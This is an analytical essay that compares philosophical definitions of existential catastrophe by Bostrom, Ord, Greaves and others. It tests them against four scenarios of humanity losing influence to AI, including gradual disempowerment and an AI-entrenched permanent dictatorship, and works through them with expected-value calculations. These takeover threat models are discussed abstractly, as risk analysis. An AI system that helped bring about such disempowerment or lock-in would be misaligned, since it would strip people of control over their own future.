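Even if nearly everyone lost influence to AI systems for good, philosophers could still disagree about whether that was an existential catastrophe. The main definitions agree about an asteroid that kills everybody. They diverge on losses that are slow, partial or possibly reversible, so it helps to apply each one to the same four scenarios:

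- **Slow collapse.** Decades of AI harms weaken society until a shock brings down civilisation. Some people survive, but their descendants never rebuild it.
- **Prosperous loss of influence.** People everywhere live comfortably, but they gradually and permanently lose any real say in what happens.
- **Permanent loss for one group.** A group that makes up 1% of humanity loses everything for good, while everyone else carries on as before.
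- **Recoverable loss.** Most of humanity loses its influence but wins it back after 75 years, about as long as Black Mississippians had to wait.

### Extinction only

On the simplest definition, only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) defines this as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. It must be premature because physics guarantees that humanity will die out eventually. The definition is not limited to our species because successors who could think and feel might have futures just as good as ours.

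None of the four scenarios qualifies under the extinction-only definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use a similar case to show that this definition is too narrow. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins harvests for decades and the last people die. Under the definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime's takeover did most of the damage. A later disaster might also kill the survivors of a slow collapse, after most of the damage was done.

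### Destruction of potential

Bostrom's definition solves this problem by including the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. In the original 2002 version he wrote only "potential", which he later changed to "potential for desirable future development", as Convergence Analysis records. The addition matters for AI because an automated economy could keep growing for millions of years without doing anyone much good.

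In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortens the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Potential can count as destroyed even if a few people might still flourish or there is a remote chance of recovery, as long as very little of it remains. Ord leaves the exact threshold vague.

Both definitions include slow collapse but exclude any loss that is recoverable. Ord explicitly excludes "new dark ages", however terrible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI, reserving its most severe category for harm from which no later action could help society recover.

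The loss of one group does not fit either. In the book's second chapter, Ord accepts that a country or culture could permanently lose its long-term potential, and that this is a similar idea. But he thinks it is very important to keep the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity as a whole.

A future in which people lose influence but stay prosperous is harder to classify. Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", which doesn't seem to fit a world where people live comfortably. But in passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he also argues that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could have achieved far more. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately but may lose most of what life could have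 offered. Comfortable powerlessness could therefore qualify, depending on how much better the future would have been with people in charge.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists permanent disempowerment as an existential endpoint of its own, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, which partly removes the need to measure how bad a comfortable but powerless life would be. But the paper also defines existential risk from AI as the risk of outcomes that destroy or drastically curtail humanity's potential. These two statements would conflict if people flourished without influence.

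### Must there be one decisive event?

Ord also uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh quotes this when setting out the decisive hypothesis.

Ord is explaining how he uses the word "catastrophe", not arguing that slow ruin is less likely or less bad. He has just acknowledged that many smaller events could add up to a terrible outcome. People might waste their whole future by treating one another badly or never doing anything worthwhile, which could be dreadful even though no catastrophe caused it.

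A decisive event also does not have to be sudden or dramatic. Ord says that people might lock in a climate disaster this century that arrives much later. The existential catastrophe would then happen at the point of no return, when humanity's potential is destroyed, even if daily life hardly changed that year. The dystopias he describes can also begin quietly, as in a world that never recognises some serious injustice and so continues it forever.

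Kasirzadeh's scenario of slow collapse therefore passes Ord's test, because the final shock is decisive. The scenario in which people lose influence but stay prosperous passes only if there is a point of no return. That point might be the year when automated police made it impossible to remove a government, even if nobody noticed at the time. If recovery became a little harder each year, there might be no such point. Ord would then have to say that the outcome was as bad as an existential catastrophe without being one.

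### How to measure potential

"Potential" can mean several things, and the choice of meaning matters more for slow losses than for sudden ones. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and Greaves each discuss three meanings.

One measure of humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. Greaves objects with a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". In it, a global dictatorship has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. The best possible future is still as good as before, so by this measure humanity has lost nothing, which Greaves thinks is clearly wrong.

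Another measure of humanity's potential is the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible policy from now on. This measure would make it very difficult to count gradual disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. Countries could in principle always agree to take decisions back from AI, so humanity's potential would stay high as long as such an agreement was possible, even if they would never make one. Greaves rejects this measure because many of the scenarios that worry people involve humanity not doing the best thing.

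The remaining option is expected value, which weights each future by its probability. In the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape, suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth nothing. The expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 = 1, a loss of 99%. Carlsmith warns that this approach requires further assumptions about how good the future is likely to be.

### Losing most of the expected value

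Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They reached this definition by considering a surveillance regime that humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It is unclear whether such a regime is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. It seems wrong to say it isn't one, because people have the same reasons to avoid it as to avoid other existential catastrophes. But if humanity did escape, the loss would not have been permanent.

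The answer is clearer if an existential catastrophe is defined as the loss of most expected value. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second one, because most of the remaining expected value is lost. If people escape instead, that is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe", a huge gain in expected value that offsets the earlier loss.

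By this definition, even a recoverable loss can be an existential catastrophe. Suppose again that a free future is worth 100 and a future without influence is worth nothing, and ignore the 75 bad years. If people lose their influence but have an 80% chance of regaining it, the expected value falls only to 80. If they have a 30% chance, it falls to 30, and that loss is large enough to qualify even if people do later recover.

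Greaves also considers judging events after the fact, by how much value humanity actually lost. A loss that people recovered from would then not count as an existential catastrophe, however hopeless things had looked. The disadvantage is that nobody could be sure at the time whether an event qualified. Even a trivial action could qualify, such as helping someone across a road, if a long chain of accidents led from it to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange but not necessarily wrong. A minister's approval of one small benefits model could also count if it eventually led to a similar loss.

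### Secret lock-in

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people may have misleading evidence about whether they can recover. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world, and people organise a resistance that they reasonably hope will succeed. In fact, advanced AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else might go on hoping until humanity ends.

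Suppose the public later discovers the truth. Let freedom be worth 100 and permanent dictatorship 10. Before the discovery, the public's evidence supported an 80% chance of winning, so the expected value on that evidence was 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. The discovery lowers it to 10. If an existential catastrophe is anything that lowers the expected value this much when people learn of it, then the discovery counts as one, even though it only revealed a catastrophe that had already happened.

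Greaves suggests two ways to avoid this result. The first, which uses a technique called counterfactual imaging, is to ask what an event would cause rather than what it would be evidence of. Discovering that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the takeover is a catastrophe but the discovery is not. The second is to use objective chances, which do not depend on what anyone knows. The chance of escape was already close to zero when the AI-backed regime took over, so the expected value fell then.

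Greaves uses objective chances in candidate definition 4.4, which is the most useful one for slow losses because it compares two times instead of looking for one event. An existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time *t*<sub>1</sub> and a later time *t*<sub>2</sub> if:

E[*V*, *p*<sub>*t*1</sub>] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>*t*2</sub>] > α (E[*V*, *p*<sub>*t*1</sub>] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>*t*1, *X*</sub>])

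- *V* is the value of everything that happens in a possible course of history.
- *p*<sub>*t*1</sub> and *p*<sub>*t*2</sub> are the objective chances of the different possible histories at the two times.
- E[*V*, *p*] is the expected value of history, given those chances.
- *X* is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and *p*<sub>*t*1, *X*</sub> gives the chances at *t*<sub>1</sub> adjusted on the assumption that *X* happens.
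- α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90%, but considers 50% reasonable too.

The left side is the fall in expected value between the two times. The bracket on the right is the value of humanity's future at *t*<sub>1</sub> relative to extinction. The printed formula has *t*<sub>2</sub> in its last term, but this report uses *t*<sub>1</sub> to match Greaves's explanation.

### A hundred small steps

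Suppose that over a century, governments and companies take 100 decisions that each hand a little more control to AI. Each decision removes 3% of the remaining expected value of humanity's future. If that value starts at 100, with extinction at 0, it is 97 after one step and 94.09 after two. After all 100 steps it is:

100 × 0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 4.8

| Steps taken | Expected value left | Share lost |
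|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 51.2 | 48.8% |
| 23 | 49.6 | 50.4% |
| 76 | 9.9 | 90.1% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 95.2% |

Humanity has lost about 95% of the expected value of its future, but no single step took more than 3% of what was left. A definition that requires one event with a large effect therefore identifies no catastrophe, unless all the steps count as one event. The loss is a catastrophe under definition 4.4, where any 23 consecutive steps are enough if α is one half, and any 76 are enough if α is 90%.

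It may be reasonable to treat the steps as a single event. Greaves lists the Industrial Revolution as a possible existential eucatastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest the rise of multicellular life. Both were long processes made up of many smaller changes. If a gain can take decades or millions of years and still be one event, a loss presumably can too. But all three find "event" a less natural word for something that fails to happen, so they might hesitate if the loss consisted mainly of governments failing to regulate AI.

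Definition 4.4 avoids that question but makes catastrophes hard to count. Each of the 78 runs of 23 consecutive steps meets the test, but the runs overlap, so it would be absurd to count 78 catastrophes. The definition works well for deciding whether humanity suffered an existential catastrophe during the century, but poorly for deciding how many it suffered or exactly when.

Expected value also already includes any loss that is bound to happen. If all 100 steps had been certain from the start, humanity's future would have been worth about 4.8 from the start, and no later interval would show a fall. The value can drop by 3% at each step only if things could have gone better. For example, there might be a 97% chance that the next step goes ahead, and a 3% chance that people refuse it and secure a future worth almost twice as much as they currently expect:

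0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 1.97 = 1

The average of the two outcomes equals the value before the decision, as it must.

This is awkward for the thesis of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition makes each step very hard to refuse. The stronger their argument, the earlier humanity would have lost most of its expected value, perhaps when the race to build capable AI became impossible to stop. Most of the catastrophe would then have happened before people noticed much erosion, and it might even have had a decisive moment of the kind Ord requires.

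Greaves does not prefer definition 4.4, despite its advantages for slow losses. Objective chances depend on the level of description. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always has a probability of 1. The relevant chances would have to come from a less fundamental theory, perhaps in economics or political science, but it is unclear which. No one could use such a theory to determine that a particular law had removed 3% of the future's value.

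Greaves instead prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value, judged by the available evidence and by what the event would cause. The word "permanent" is meant to exclude a short burst of suffering so great that it outweighs the loss of the whole future. It could also exclude a loss of influence that people later reverse, if "permanent" refers to what actually happens, not what people had reason to expect. Under this definition too, the 100 steps qualify only if they count as one event.

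### One per cent of humanity

Suppose that a group makes up 1% of humanity in this and every later generation, and that its members' lives permanently lose all their value. If the value of the future is the sum of how well everyone's life goes, with each person counting equally, it falls by 1%. That is far below a threshold of 50%, whether the loss takes a day or a century.

The group's loss could still qualify, but only if it also caused the rest of humanity to lose nearly half the value of its own future (1 + 0.495 × 99 ≈ 50). A smaller effect on everyone else would make the loss an existential risk factor, in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's sense, rather than a catastrophe in itself.

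The answer might also change if groups have value of their own, beyond the welfare of their members. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could count. But to count, the loss of one people would have to remove about half of all the value in humanity's future. If there were 5,000 peoples of equal value and nothing else mattered, losing one would remove only 0.02%. The case for calling the loss existential is stronger if it is measured against the group's own future, although Ord rejects that use of the term.

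The loss can still be important even though it falls short of the threshold. On the same assumptions, a one-percentage-point chance of extinction would also reduce the expected value from 100 to 99. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic should therefore consider the loss and the risk equally bad. With his figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, each is equivalent to losing 10<sup>14</sup> lives.

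This comparison holds only if the loss continues through every future generation. If a group's great-grandchildren live as well as everyone else, the group has lost far less by this measure, even if its language and institutions are gone forever.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a similar comparison to argue against making reducing existential risk the only priority. In its example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If civilisation's full value is set at 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would choose the government, even though it is the worse option.

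The article also quotes Bostrom's view that the concept is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously between those extremes. Slow disempowerment could produce almost any result on that scale, depending on how many people lose influence, how much they lose and whether they get it back. Convergence Analysis proposes calling permanent but partial losses "non-existential trajectory changes".

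### The four scenarios compared

In the table, a "large fraction" means more than half. The final shock in a slow collapse removes most of the remaining expected value, so it meets the definitions based on expected value even if earlier harms had already reduced that value. It does not meet them if the collapse was already almost certain before the shock, because the main loss of expected value then came earlier.

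| Definition | Slow collapse | Prosperous loss of influence | Permanent loss for one group | Recoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom: permanent and drastic destruction of potential | Yes | Yes, if people could otherwise have had a far better future | No | No |
| Ord: destruction of potential by one decisive event | Yes, at the final shock | Only if that is true and there was a point of no return | No | No |
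| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*: extinction, collapse or permanent disempowerment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Greaves, after the fact: most of the future's value really lost | Yes | Yes, if powerlessness costs more than half the value | No, unless everyone else loses nearly half too | No |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: one event removes most of the expected value | Yes, usually at the final shock | Only if the steps count as one event and together remove more than half | No, with the same exception | Yes, if recovery was unlikely when the loss happened |
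| Greaves, definition 4.4: most of the expected value lost between two times | Yes | Yes, if the expected value falls by more than half | No, with the same exception | Yes, if recovery was unlikely at the later time |
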